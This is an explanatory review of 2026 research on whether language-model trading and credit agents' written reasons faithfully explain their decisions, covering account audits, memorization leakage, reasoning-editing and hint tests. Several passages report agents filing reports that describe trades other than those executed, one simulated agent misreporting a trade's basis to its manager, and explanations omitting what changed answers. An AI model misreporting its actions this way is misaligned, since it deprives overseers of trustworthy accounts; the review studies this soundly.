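*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that reason better also trade better, as many developers hope. Agents with roles such as economist, risk specialist or technical analyst proposed portfolios, criticised each other's proposals and revised their own. The system then combined the results into one portfolio and held it for a quarter. The main experiments used 35 scenarios from late 2021 to 2025, each with 3 to 35 stocks. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5 scored their reasoning from 0 to 1 for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and soundness of causal claims.

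Across 210 runs, the reasoning score correlated at 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio and 0.03 with the return, and neither correlation differed significantly from zero. Huang and colleagues also compared 105 pairs of runs, with and without an intervention in the debate, and found that changes in the score did not predict changes in performance.

However, the scores varied very little, averaging 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so these runs can't show whether very poor reasoning would hurt returns. More detailed prompts raised the average score from about 0.72 to 0.84. But those prompts asked for cited evidence and explicit causal claims, which were also among the scoring criteria, so the scores may have risen partly because the agents were told to include what the criteria rewarded. In a comparison on the 35 scenarios, portfolios averaged from three agents returned 4.1% a quarter with the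 most detailed prompts and 4.2% with basic ones. The detailed prompts reduced volatility from 21% to 18%, partly because the agents held 17% of the portfolio in cash instead of 8%.

Returns can't show whether the agents' reasons were faithful, but Huang and colleagues describe some failures that are more informative. In one set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the economist while GPT-5-mini played the risk specialist and the judge. In 10 of its 17 runs, the agents' reasoning was coherent but their portfolios did not match it. In a separate comparison, three line-ups of models from different providers produced the same equal-weight portfolio in a scenario of severe market stress. A simple default may have determined that portfolio regardless of the agents' arguments.

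A rationale might also leave out pressure to agree, another possible cause of a trade. In a five-round debate, four agents initially proposed holding between 10% and 50% in cash and ended between 55% and 61%. If an agent raised its cash share because the others had, an explanation that cites only interest rates is incomplete. To preserve disagreement, Huang and colleagues told agents whose portfolios were converging to change no more than 10% of their portfolio in a revision. This raised the Sharpe ratio by a statistically significant 0.14 with two agents, but the gain with a third agent was 0.04 and not significant. The benefit is therefore uncertain, but the two-agent result suggests that the debate itself influenced the portfolios.

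### Reasons given one stock at a time

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) introduced TradeArena, a test system that records an agent's rationale, the portfolio weights it proposed and the weights that a risk check approved. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made 40 hourly decisions on 51 US stocks. Both sometimes proposed very large positions in two stocks whose prices move almost together.

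| Model | Pair | Correlation | Combined weight wanted | Combined weight approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Alphabet's two listed share classes | 0.994 | 160% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Exxon Mobil and Chevron | 0.905 | 160% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alphabet's two listed share classes | 0.994 | 100% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Home Depot and Lowe's | 0.924 | 100% | 8.0% |

The agents mostly justified each stock separately, for instance by citing its recent momentum, and rarely mentioned correlation or diversification. Both Alphabet share classes are stakes in the same company, so a separate argument for each counts the same evidence twice. These reasons may explain why an agent chose each stock, but they don't explain why it chose to hold both at that size.

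Xue calls this a correlation blind spot. The examples show that the agents failed to allow for correlation in these cases, but not that they preferred correlated pairs to unrelated ones. Xue also points out that the risk check made far more cuts for the language models (2,924 for GPT-5.5 and 1,200 for Gemini) than for a conventional optimiser that takes correlations into account (357). But the number of cuts is a poor measure of the blind spot. The check made 2,040 cuts for a plain buy-and-hold portfolio, more than for Gemini. It also capped single stocks at 8%, so it would have cut positions this large whatever their correlation.

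The risk check set the position's final size, as with the cap on the carmaker holding, so the stated reasons explain only part of the position.

In another experiment, Xue varied what the agents were told about how the risk check had treated their earlier orders. Five models made weekly decisions for a year on a stock index, Bitcoin and Ether, and in separate runs received true reports, false reports or none. Late in the year, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed a total exposure of 61% of the portfolio with true reports, 89% with false ones and 101% with none. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 107%, 102% and 102%. If Gemini attributed a small position to its earlier risk reports, these results would support that explanation, but they would cast doubt on the same explanation from Kimi. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there was only one run for each model and type of report.

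### Reports checked against the account

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, compared agents' reports with what happened in their accounts. Thirteen language models traded ten stocks from Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, in a simulation with real prices. Each made three decisions a day from March to June 2026, for a total of 3,198. Liu and colleagues applied eight checks:

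- Four checks on execution ask whether the agent filed a valid report, and whether its report, its order and the system's response match the change in the account.
- Two checks on evidence ask whether the rationale distorts or contradicts its sources, and whether it leaves out important facts that were available at the time.
- One check compares what the agent writes about its holdings, costs and profits with the account records.
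- One check asks whether successive trades in the same stock fit together, given the earlier reasons and any new information.

To avoid hindsight bias, the researchers listed the important facts without looking at the agent's report, its trade or later prices. Two annotators with a finance background made the judgements that required reading, and agreed about 96% of the time.

The models traded at 1,070 decision points, and 73% of these had at least one gap, meaning a check that failed or that the records couldn't settle. The rate ranged from 52% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Evidence gaps were the most common, at 67% of the points, and nearly all were confirmed failures. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.8%, but had gaps at 68% of the points where it traded, so a fund that looked only at returns would have missed them.

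Qwen3 235B filed a valid report every time it traded, but in a quarter of those cases the report described a different trade from the one in the account. Such a report can't faithfully explain the actual trade, however sensible it sounds. Misreporting may also not always be accidental, since a trading agent in a simulation has misreported the basis of a trade to its manager.

The check for missing facts mainly tests the quality of the analysis. Suppose an agent buys shares because revenue has grown and ignores large losses in the same filing. A report that mentions only revenue fails the check, even though it states the agent's reason correctly. The agent could pass by adding a sentence about the losses, even though they played no part in the decision.

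Liu and colleagues also replayed the accounts without the trades that failed certain checks. Removing those with evidence gaps raised the average return by 8.9 percentage points, while removing the same number of trades at random raised it by about 5.3 points. The 3.6-point difference was within the range that random removal often produced, so it is weak evidence that badly justified trades performed worse. However, the Sharpe ratio improved more than in nearly all of the random trials, so there may be some connection between poor evidence and poor trades.

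### When the model remembers the outcome

When a trading agent is tested on past dates, its language model's training data may cover what happened next. Suppose someone reruns the carmaker example two years later with a newer model, whose training data includes articles about how far the shares rose after the company raised its delivery targets. The model answers "buy" and cites the targets. The news is real and supports the purchase, and the purchase makes money, but the model may have answered "buy" because it learned about the price rise in training.

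Altered inputs can help to separate the two causes.

| Change to the test | If the news caused the trade | If memory caused the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the news but keep the company's name and the date | The trade should change | The trade should stay the same |
| Hide the name and the date but keep the news | The trade should stay much the same | The trade is likely to change |

In the *Profit Mirage* experiments, most predictions stayed the same when the news was reversed. Darmanin and Vella hid company names as a precaution. Neither test is conclusive on its own. Hiding a name also removes background knowledge, such as what the company makes, which might change the trade. An agent may also ignore reversed news because the prices give it good reasons for its trade.

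Xue hid the calendar dates in tests based on the fall in technology shares in 2022 and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. This makes the events harder for a model to recognise, but it might still work out the year if it can see the share symbols and prices. Xue also describes an automatic check that flags reasons citing news, earnings or regulation when the agent's input contained none. Such reasons must come from memory or invention, so the check can detect some uses of memory without rerunning the agent. It can't detect when a model remembers the outcome but cites only the news it received.

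A search tool can reveal the outcome even if the model doesn't remember it. In the *TRUSTTRADE* tests covering early 2024, agents that used only sentiment data seemed to do well. Li and colleagues warn that these agents searched for the data online, where later information could leak in. To reduce the problem, the team ran further tests day by day in early 2026.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have memorized which stocks did well. This would also affect their main result. If a portfolio did well because of memorization, its return would have little to do with the quality of the agents' arguments, and the correlation between the two would be low even if good reasoning normally helps.

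AlphaQuanter's test is less exposed to memorization, because its underlying models date from 2024 and the test prices from 2025. The models may still have remembered some of the data used to train the agent, which covered September 2022 to March 2024. Training rewarded the right trade regardless of how the model reached it, so it could have encouraged the model to recall an outcome and present it as analysis. Such recall would not have helped in 2025, so the agent's good results that year suggest that it had also learned something else. Those results are not evidence that its written reasons drove its trades.

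Live tests such as LiveTradeBench prevent models from remembering outcomes, because the outcomes haven't happened yet, but models can still make errors based on older memories. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 stocks of the main Spanish index every month from April 2025 to January 2026, and recorded each set of scores before the month's returns were known. The models still sometimes relied on outdated or invented information. If a model based a score on an outdated profit figure, citing that figure would be a faithful explanation of the score but would mislead an investor about the company.

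A live test is also no longer live when someone repeats it on saved data with a newer model. Liu and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Sol on the market data they had saved from March to June 2026. It made 96 trades with no gaps in the execution or account checks, but 41 had evidence gaps. They caution that the model may have seen information about those months in training, which makes its 4.9% return hard to interpret. They consider the checks still useful because they compare the agent's text with saved records. But none of the checks alters what the model reads, so they cannot rule out that the other 55 trades depended on prices memorized in training.

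## Testing written reasoning by changing it

Comparing an agent's report with saved records can expose false statements, but not true ones that had nothing to do with the trade. To find out whether a stated reason mattered, a tester has to change something and run the model again. One option is to edit the reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before its answer, and see whether the answer changes. Another is to edit the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the edit. A trade memo can pass one test and fail the other. If an agent works out its order step by step, editing a step may well change the order, yet the trace might never mention the price pattern that led the agent to those steps.

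Most experiments of this kind use exam questions, poker hands or short case descriptions, so they are only indirect evidence about trading agents.

### Reversing the first step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, edited the reasoning of an agent that ran on GPT-4o.

1. The agent answers a question and writes its reasoning in steps.
2. A language model rewrites the first step so that it contradicts the original.
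3. The agent continues from the rewritten step, with new later steps and a new answer.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1.

The sensitivity score is

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$$

where $a$ is the original answer, $a^*$ is the answer after the edit and $S$ is their similarity. If the answer stays nearly the same despite a strong contradiction, Khanzadeh counts a violation, meaning that the answer did not depend on the reasoning.

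| Type of question | Average sensitivity | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, replacing a reasoning step with a denial that humans cause global warming barely changed the final answer, which had a similarity of 0.97 to the original. Khanzadeh concludes that the agent answers factual questions from what it learned in training and that the trace has little effect on the answer.

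An unchanged answer does not show that the written reasoning made no difference, because the agent often notices the contradiction and corrects it in a later step, as Khanzadeh also describes. Suppose a tester changes the first step to "Paris is not the capital of France" and the agent continues with "That is wrong, Paris is the capital." The answer stays the same, but it could depend entirely on the correction. To show that the text made no difference, the tester would also have to stop the agent from correcting it.

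The numbers are uncertain too. Khanzadeh mentions 500 questions in one place and 30 audited traces in another. The percentages can't all come from the same 30 traces, because 96% requires at least 23 science questions and 92% requires at least 12 general knowledge questions, for a total of at least 35. The study also has no control runs with an unedited first step, so we can't tell how often the answers change by chance.

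Unlike a geography question, a live trade has no well-known answer, so an agent that calculates something from new company accounts may behave more like the agent did in mathematics. In a test on past dates, the model may have learned the later share price in training, so the factual questions could be the better comparison. Both comparisons are guesses, because nobody has run this experiment on trades.

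### Planting a flawed argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) reports a larger test of 12 open-weight reasoning models on 7,186 problems in code, mathematics, logic, tables, medical abstracts, law and the review of research papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that led to a wrong answer. Han and colleagues placed this argument at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

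They score two properties. An output has stance consistency if its reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or if the text points out the specific error that made it switch. The planted argument has causal influence if it changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer. The score for one problem is

$$\text{RF} = \chi(o)\,\chi(o')\,\kappa(o,o')$$

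where $o$ is the ordinary output and $o'$ is the output after the planted argument. $\chi$ is 1 for a consistent output and $\kappa$ is 1 if the argument had causal influence. A single zero makes the model unfaithful on that problem.

Suppose a trading agent normally argues for buying a share, and a tester inserts into its written reasoning an argument that falling demand is a reason to sell. If the agent then argues for selling and sells, it passes. If it argues for selling but buys without comment, something other than the written argument determined the trade. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

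The models were unfaithful in 49.7% of the cases counted, which were those where the planted argument opposed the model's original reasoning. Qwen3-32B passed most often, at 73%, and Magistral-Small least often, at 26%. The average pass rate was 24% for code and 28% for mathematics, compared with 70% for law. Larger models did not consistently do better. The larger of two Qwen3 models did much better than the smaller, but the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did slightly worse.

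Without a planted argument, 99% of Qwen3-32B's outputs were consistent, as were 93% of those from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Most failures appeared only when a model had to deal with a flawed argument it hadn't written, so the results with planted arguments don't mean that half of all ordinary traces are unfaithful. But ordinary consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model can reach an answer first and then write a coherent case for it.

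The agent in Project Ariadne depended on its reasoning most in mathematics, yet mathematics had one of the lowest scores here. Part of the difference comes from the definition. Its formula gives zero for causal influence to a model that openly identifies the planted flaw and returns to its original answer, because neither conclusion has changed. Han and colleagues present one self-correction as a faithful response, so their scoring may be more lenient than the formula. But a lack of causal influence accounts for 54% of the failures in mathematics, and in some of those the model may have caught the mistake.

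The training results are more relevant to trading agents. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. For MiMo-7B, the pass rate was 60% after training on worked examples and 46% after further reinforcement learning. For Olmo-3-7B, it fell from 61% to 51%. They suggest this happened because the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in the right format, but not reasoning that leads to the answer. AlphaQuanter's reward also didn't depend on whether the reasons were true. It is not yet known whether reinforcement learning on trades has the same effect.

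A fund also cannot assume that an agent with accurate predictions has faithful reasoning. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant correlation (0.09) between accuracy and faithfulness.

Closed models are harder to test because their suppliers usually don't let customers edit the reasoning. In a separate trial on mathematics, Han and colleagues put the flawed argument into an earlier message and asked the model to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 87% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 13%, but GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's and criticised it. That response is sensible, and it is little evidence of whether GPT-5.1's answers depend on its own reasoning. A fund that rents a closed model would have the same problem.

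### From the reasoning to the order

When an agent writes a trade memo, its conclusion may not follow from its reasoning, or its order may not match its conclusion. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) measured these two failures separately in Texas Hold'em poker, where a program can calculate a reasonable action from the chance of winning and the size of the bet.

The agents nearly always did what they had concluded. When they had to write their decision on a separate line, their action differed from it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A program that searched the text for phrases such as "should raise" reported mismatches of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini, often because it picked up an option that the agent had considered and rejected. A fund that scanned trade memos for phrases such as "should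 buy" could make the same mistake.

To examine agents' reasoning, Wang had them write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. The pot odds are the cost of staying in the hand as a share of the pot including that payment. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning and pot odds of 0.167. Under the rule, it should have raised, because the difference was more than 0.05, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

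Haiku made errors like this, with reasonable estimates but a conclusion that contradicts the stated rule, in 11% of its decisions, and DeepSeek in 3%. Of Haiku's errors, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule required. The rule itself may explain part of that pattern, because raising is the boldest action, so any departure from an instruction to raise is cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of its decisions to 6.8%, which suggests that they were not just arithmetic failures.

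A contradiction of this kind doesn't make the whole explanation unfaithful. Haiku may have called because the hand was marginal, in which case the agent gave its true reason and ignored the rule it had just stated. Wang's checks compare parts of the text with each other and with the action, but they don't edit the text, so they can't show which part determined the decision. They take little effort to run, though, and a fund could apply them to every memo that states a numerical rule, such as buying when the forecast return exceeds 0.5%.

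### Hints in the question

Hint experiments change the input instead of the reasoning. A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint such as "My teacher mentioned that the answer is C." If the model switches to C and its explanation never mentions the teacher, the explanation leaves out a cause of the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) used this design and found that models did not always acknowledge the hints that had changed their answers.

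Mayne and colleagues point out that such tests become less useful as models improve. A model that ignores the teacher has no influence to acknowledge, so the test reveals nothing about its explanations. The researchers quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company acknowledged having no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

More recent measurements cover two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, count false mentions as well as omissions, because a model that blamed the teacher every time would otherwise get a perfect score. Their measure is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the added text changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose the text changes 50 answers out of 100.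 If the model mentions it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others, the correlation is

$$\frac{40 \times 40 - 10 \times 10}{50 \times 50} = 0.6$$

For opinions such as the teacher's, Llama scored 0.038 and Qwen3 0.058, so their explanations gave almost no indication of whether the opinion had changed the answer. Larger models may do better or worse.

### Training models to mention what changed their answers

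Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve these scores. They added either an opinion about the answer or a random word to a question, such as "secretly" in a sentence about someone working late. A model received a reward of 1 if it mentioned added text that had changed its answer or left out added text that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. They trained the models on two sets of questions, about social situations and about whether one sentence follows from another. They tested them on unseen questions from those sets and on two new sets about common sense.

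| Model and added text | Before training, familiar sets | After training, familiar sets | After training, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1, opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3, opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

Training clearly worked on familiar kinds of question. On new kinds, only Qwen3 with opinions kept its full gain, while Llama kept part of its own. For random words, the scores on new question sets were close to zero, and Qwen3's was hardly better than its 0.069 before training. The abstract gives only the best of the four results, 0.691.

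The models also show little sign of having learned a general habit of disclosure. Cheah and colleagues highlight a score of 0.178 for a Llama model that was trained on one kind of added text and tested on the other. They describe this as a transfer from random words to opinions, but their table lists the score under opinions to random words and gives only 0.057 for random words to opinions. An agent that learned to disclose a colleague's opinion might therefore still leave out a misleading chart.

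Some of the improvement may have causes other than better disclosure. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues labelled each addition by whether it changed the model's answer, and they never updated those labels. As training changed the model, its answers may have drifted towards the labels. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of a false mention but gives the reader less to check.

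In another experiment, the researchers trained models only to predict whether an addition had changed their answer. The models improved at this on familiar data, but their explanations still didn't mention the influence. A model may therefore have some information about what affected its decision that it leaves out of a memo, so asking it directly might reveal more.

### Informative but incomplete

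The best evidence for self-explanations is the prediction study by Mayne and colleagues. Giving other models a model's explanation raised their accuracy in predicting its answers by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the gap to perfect accuracy (the normalised gain).

| Model that wrote the explanations | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
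| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

All 18 models had a positive gain on average, which would be very unlikely if their explanations were unrelated to their behaviour. But an explanation can score well and still leave out something important. Suppose an agent buys a share only if earnings have risen and the price has risen over the past month. If its memo reads "Bought because earnings rose", it omits the price condition.

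| Earnings | Price | Agent | Prediction without the memo | Prediction with the memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Up | Down | Doesn't buy | Buys | Buys |
| Down | Up | Doesn't buy | Buys | Doesn't buy |
| Down | Down | Doesn't buy | Buys | Doesn't buy |

An observer who expects the agent to repeat its purchase is right in one case out of four without the memo, and an observer who uses the memo is right in three. The normalised gain is (75 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 67%. This is nearly twice the highest overall score of any model in the study, even though the memo omits one of the agent's two conditions. The score also depends on which cases the tester chooses, and the memo would be useless if only the price changed.

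Several details in Mayne and colleagues' results also call for caution. Predictors often expected an answer to change when it didn't, and part of the benefit of the explanations came from correcting this. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from the explanations, while the other three gained about 11 or 12. Explanations by models from other families were nearly as useful. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other families. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that an outside model could supply by reasoning about the case, and only a small part was specific to the model that answered.

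The gain also varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes diagnosis to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. One Gemma model's explanations of its moral choices were so misleading that its gain was −30.4%. The subjects did not include trading, so a fund would have to measure the gain on its own kind of decision.

For Qwen3 models, the short explanations written for users were more useful for predicting behaviour than the full reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. A compliance officer may therefore learn more about an agent's likely behaviour from a brief trade memo than from its full reasoning. The full reasoning is still worth keeping because it may include a step that the memo omits. All of these experiments used models with no obvious reason to hide anything, and it is unclear how informative explanations would be from a model trying to evade a monitor.

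### Testing a trade memo

A fund's hypothetical trading agent reads a company's earnings report, the news and sixty days of prices, then chooses a trade. Its memo recommends buying because earnings beat expectations. The agent's output varies between runs, so the fund runs it 20 times with the same inputs, then makes two edits and runs it 20 times with each.

| Version | Runs that end in a purchase |
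|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 18 of 20 |
| Earnings sentence reversed in the trace | 17 of 20 |
| Price history removed from the input | 4 of 20 |

If removing the prices had no effect, a gap as large as 18 against 4 would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 experiments. The decision therefore depended on the price history, and a memo that cites only earnings leaves out an important cause.

An agent that normally receives prices may refuse to trade when they are missing, whatever they would have shown, so this result doesn't show that the agent bought because the price had been rising. To separate these possibilities, the fund could run a swap test with the price history from another day. If purchases return to about 18, the agent needed some price history but not this particular one. If they stay near 4, the actual price pattern mattered.

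The earnings result is much weaker evidence. An agent with a 90% chance of buying in each unedited run would buy in 17 or fewer of 20 runs about a third of the time, so the drop from 18 to 17 could easily be chance. But 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, because a 95% confidence interval includes a fall of about 27 percentage points in the purchase rate.

Even if thousands of runs showed no difference, that result would apply only to the sentence in the trace. The true earnings are still in the input, so the agent can reread them and correct the reversed sentence, as the agent in Project Ariadne often did. The fund should therefore also reverse the earnings in the input. If purchases then fall to 6, the earnings influenced the decision, and the memo gave a real but incomplete reason. If 17 remain, the earnings probably had little effect on their own that day. They could still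 have been one of two sufficient reasons, for instance if good news about demand would have led to a purchase anyway.

If the agent runs on a closed model, the fund may only be able to do tests that change the input. With these, the fund can check whether earnings and prices affected the decision, but not whether the agent's written argument did.

The results in the table could support adding to the memo that the agent's decision depended on having the price history, but they do not yet allow the fund to confirm the memo's claim that the agent bought because of the earnings.

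## Credit scores explained by language models

Credit is a convenient area for checking language models' explanations of decisions because a loan application is a short list of named facts, such as income, loan amount and past defaults. A tester can change one fact at a time and see how the score changes. Some language models score the borrower and explain their own scores, while others only describe a score that another model produced. Most studies of either kind judge the explanations against SHAP attributions. The studies in this section do not cover trading.

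### Models that score the borrower themselves

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on three tasks. The models had to predict whether Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, whether borrowers would repay their loans, and whether finance employees in Hong Kong would fail to renew their licences. Only the loan task concerns consumer credit.

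1. The model receives one case as a list of feature names and values, and returns a probability.
2. SHAP estimates how much each feature moved that probability, for 250 cases per task.
3. For each numerical feature, the researchers calculate the correlation between its values and its attributions. Above 0.1 counts as "positive", below −0.1 as "negative", and anything in between as "neutral".
4. In a separate prompt, the model sees only the feature's name and the task, and answers whether the feature's impact is positive, neutral or negative. In one version it also gives a short rationale.

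The self-explanation is right if the answer in step 4 matches the direction in step 3. Random guessing would match a third of the time. The table shows the number of matches when the prompt asked for a rationale, and the averages for both versions.

| Model | Bankruptcy | Loans | Licences | Average | Average without rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 13 of 20 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 15 | 57% | 50% |
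| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 15 | 47% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 37% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 20 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 29% | 25% |

Guessing would match about 16 of the 47 features. Gemma matched 27, which is unlikely to be luck, but Llama matched 21, Mistral 16 and Qwen 14. Asking for a rationale raised every model's average score, but the score fell in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and task, so the benefit was less consistent than AlMarri and colleagues describe.

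Some of the mismatches may come from the wording of the question. In the bankruptcy task, "positive" means that a higher value makes bankruptcy more likely. A model that has learned that profits protect a company might call their impact "positive" in the everyday sense, which would count as an error. In the loan task, the predicted outcome is repayment, so the two meanings are the same. Average agreement was 52% for loans, compared with 36% for bankruptcy and 40% for licences. This fits the wording explanation, although consumer loans may also be more familiar to the models.

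A related explanation from AlMarri and colleagues is that the models respond to words such as "cash" or "profit" in a feature's name rather than to how the feature affects their own predictions. They suggest repeating the test after replacing the names with neutral labels.

Even with clearer wording, this test would provide little evidence about any single decision. A model might correctly answer that a high debt burden usually makes repayment less likely, but have turned down a particular applicant for another reason. The SHAP values used for comparison are also uncertain. To limit computation, AlMarri and colleagues estimated each case's values from four random orderings of the features and five baseline cases. This still took about 1.3 million model calls, and they acknowledge that other settings could give different attributions.

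A month earlier, much of the same team had compared three language models with LightGBM, a conventional tree-based model, on loans from the US platform LendingClub. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) reports that LightGBM ranked a repaid loan above a defaulted one in 73% of pairs, compared with between 61% and 67% for the language models.

The three language models' self-explanations did better here, but the paper checks only two of 21 features, too few to estimate a rate of agreement. All three linked a high debt-to-income ratio to a lower chance of repayment. SHAP values showed the same direction for two models, but for Gemma, high ratios raised the estimated chance of repayment. For the loan's sub-grade, a fine-grained credit rating, all three self-explanations matched the SHAP values. Gemma was also the most accurate of the three models,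 so better predictions did not guarantee a correct self-explanation.

### Writing the explanation before the decision

In the LightGBM comparison, each language model also wrote a short explanation for every loan, but the required format put the probability first, so the explanation couldn't have influenced it. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, reversed this order by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on US mortgage applications to write its reasoning first, then an explanation, and then a decision to approve or deny. One stage of training rewarded correct decisions, and a later stage rewarded plain and polite language in the notes to applicants.

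With the prompt for loan officers, accuracy rose from 63% before training to 85%, close to the 88% of XGBoost, another tree-based model. Three loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations in 24 of 30 comparisons, and members of the public preferred them in 78% of 536 comparisons. These ratings measure plausibility. The raters also saw the decisions, and the untrained model got far more of them wrong, so some raters may have preferred the better decision rather than the better explanation. The model writes its explanation before its decision, so the explanation can affect the decision, but Cheng and colleagues didn't edit explanations to see whether the decisions changed.

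Their figures also suggest a problem with writing for two audiences. Cheng and colleagues report that the training in tone left decisions essentially unchanged. Accuracy for the applicant version fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 82.5%, but the pattern of errors changed.

| Applicant version | Before tone training | After tone training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved applications that the model also approved | 88.9% | 96.7% |
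| Share of the model's approvals that were correct | 89.8% | 83.0% |

Lenders had approved about 75% of the applications in the data. Before the tone training, the model therefore approved about 0.75 × 0.889 / 0.898, or 74%. Afterwards it approved about 87%. The loan officer version doesn't use the tone training, so it also approves about 74%. For at least one application in eight, then, the officer and the applicant would read reasons for opposite decisions, and at most one of the two notes could explain the lender's decision.

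### A language model that describes an ensemble

Language models are less accurate than tree-based models in these comparisons, so a lender may prefer to use another model to score the borrower and a language model only to write the explanation. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built such a system for a public data set of 32,581 loan applications.

1. Five base models each estimate the probability of default. Four are sets of decision trees with different settings, and one is a neural network.
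2. A small neural network, the meta-learner, combines the five estimates into one.
3. SHAP and LIME explain the first two steps together, as a single function of the original features.
4. The system rescales the two sets of results, averages them, and passes the four largest factors to Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which writes the explanation.

The base models and the meta-learner form a stacked system. Phi-2 runs after the decision and can't affect it, so its explanation is faithful only if the attributions are right and Phi-2 reports them correctly.

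| | Ensemble | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.954 | 0.940 | 0.866 |
| Defaults missed, of 1,422 | 364 | 370 | 473 |
| Good borrowers flagged, of 5,095 | 40 | 44 | 570 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The ensemble's lead over the random forest is statistically significant, but among 6,517 applications the ensemble caught just six more defaults and flagged four fewer good borrowers. Pratama and Tseng estimate that this reduces the cost of errors by less than 2%, and they question whether that justifies the work of governing six models instead of one. Logistic regression, which is inherently interpretable, did much worse on these data.

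### Where SHAP and LIME disagree

Using two explanation methods is supposed to make the result more reliable. Pratama and Tseng found that the two methods shared 8 of their top 10 features. That is only about two more than expected by chance, because two random lists of ten drawn from the 17 features would share about six.

The methods agreed less about the order. Eight features form 28 pairs, and SHAP and LIME put 20 of these pairs in the same order and 8 in the opposite order. Kendall's rank correlation is the difference divided by the total:

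$$\tau = \frac{20 - 8}{28} \approx 0.43$$

With so few features, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). LIME and SHAP shared only one of their top three features, which matter most for an explanation. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP.

Part of the difference may come from the samples, since SHAP covered 100 applicants and LIME only 50. The methods also make different comparisons. SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline, while LIME compares the applicant with slightly altered copies. Both can be right and still produce different rankings, but an average of the two doesn't represent either comparison. The order then determines which four factors Phi-2 receives. On average, those four account for 72% of an applicant's total attribution, so the other 28% is missing from the language model's input. Pratama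 and Tseng suggest choosing factors that appear on both lists and ignoring their order.

They also examined whether each feature pushed risk in the same direction for different applicants. Income pushed risk in its more common direction for only 53 of the 100 applicants, which they describe as close to a coin flip. They warn that a statement such as "your income increased the risk" therefore has little support.

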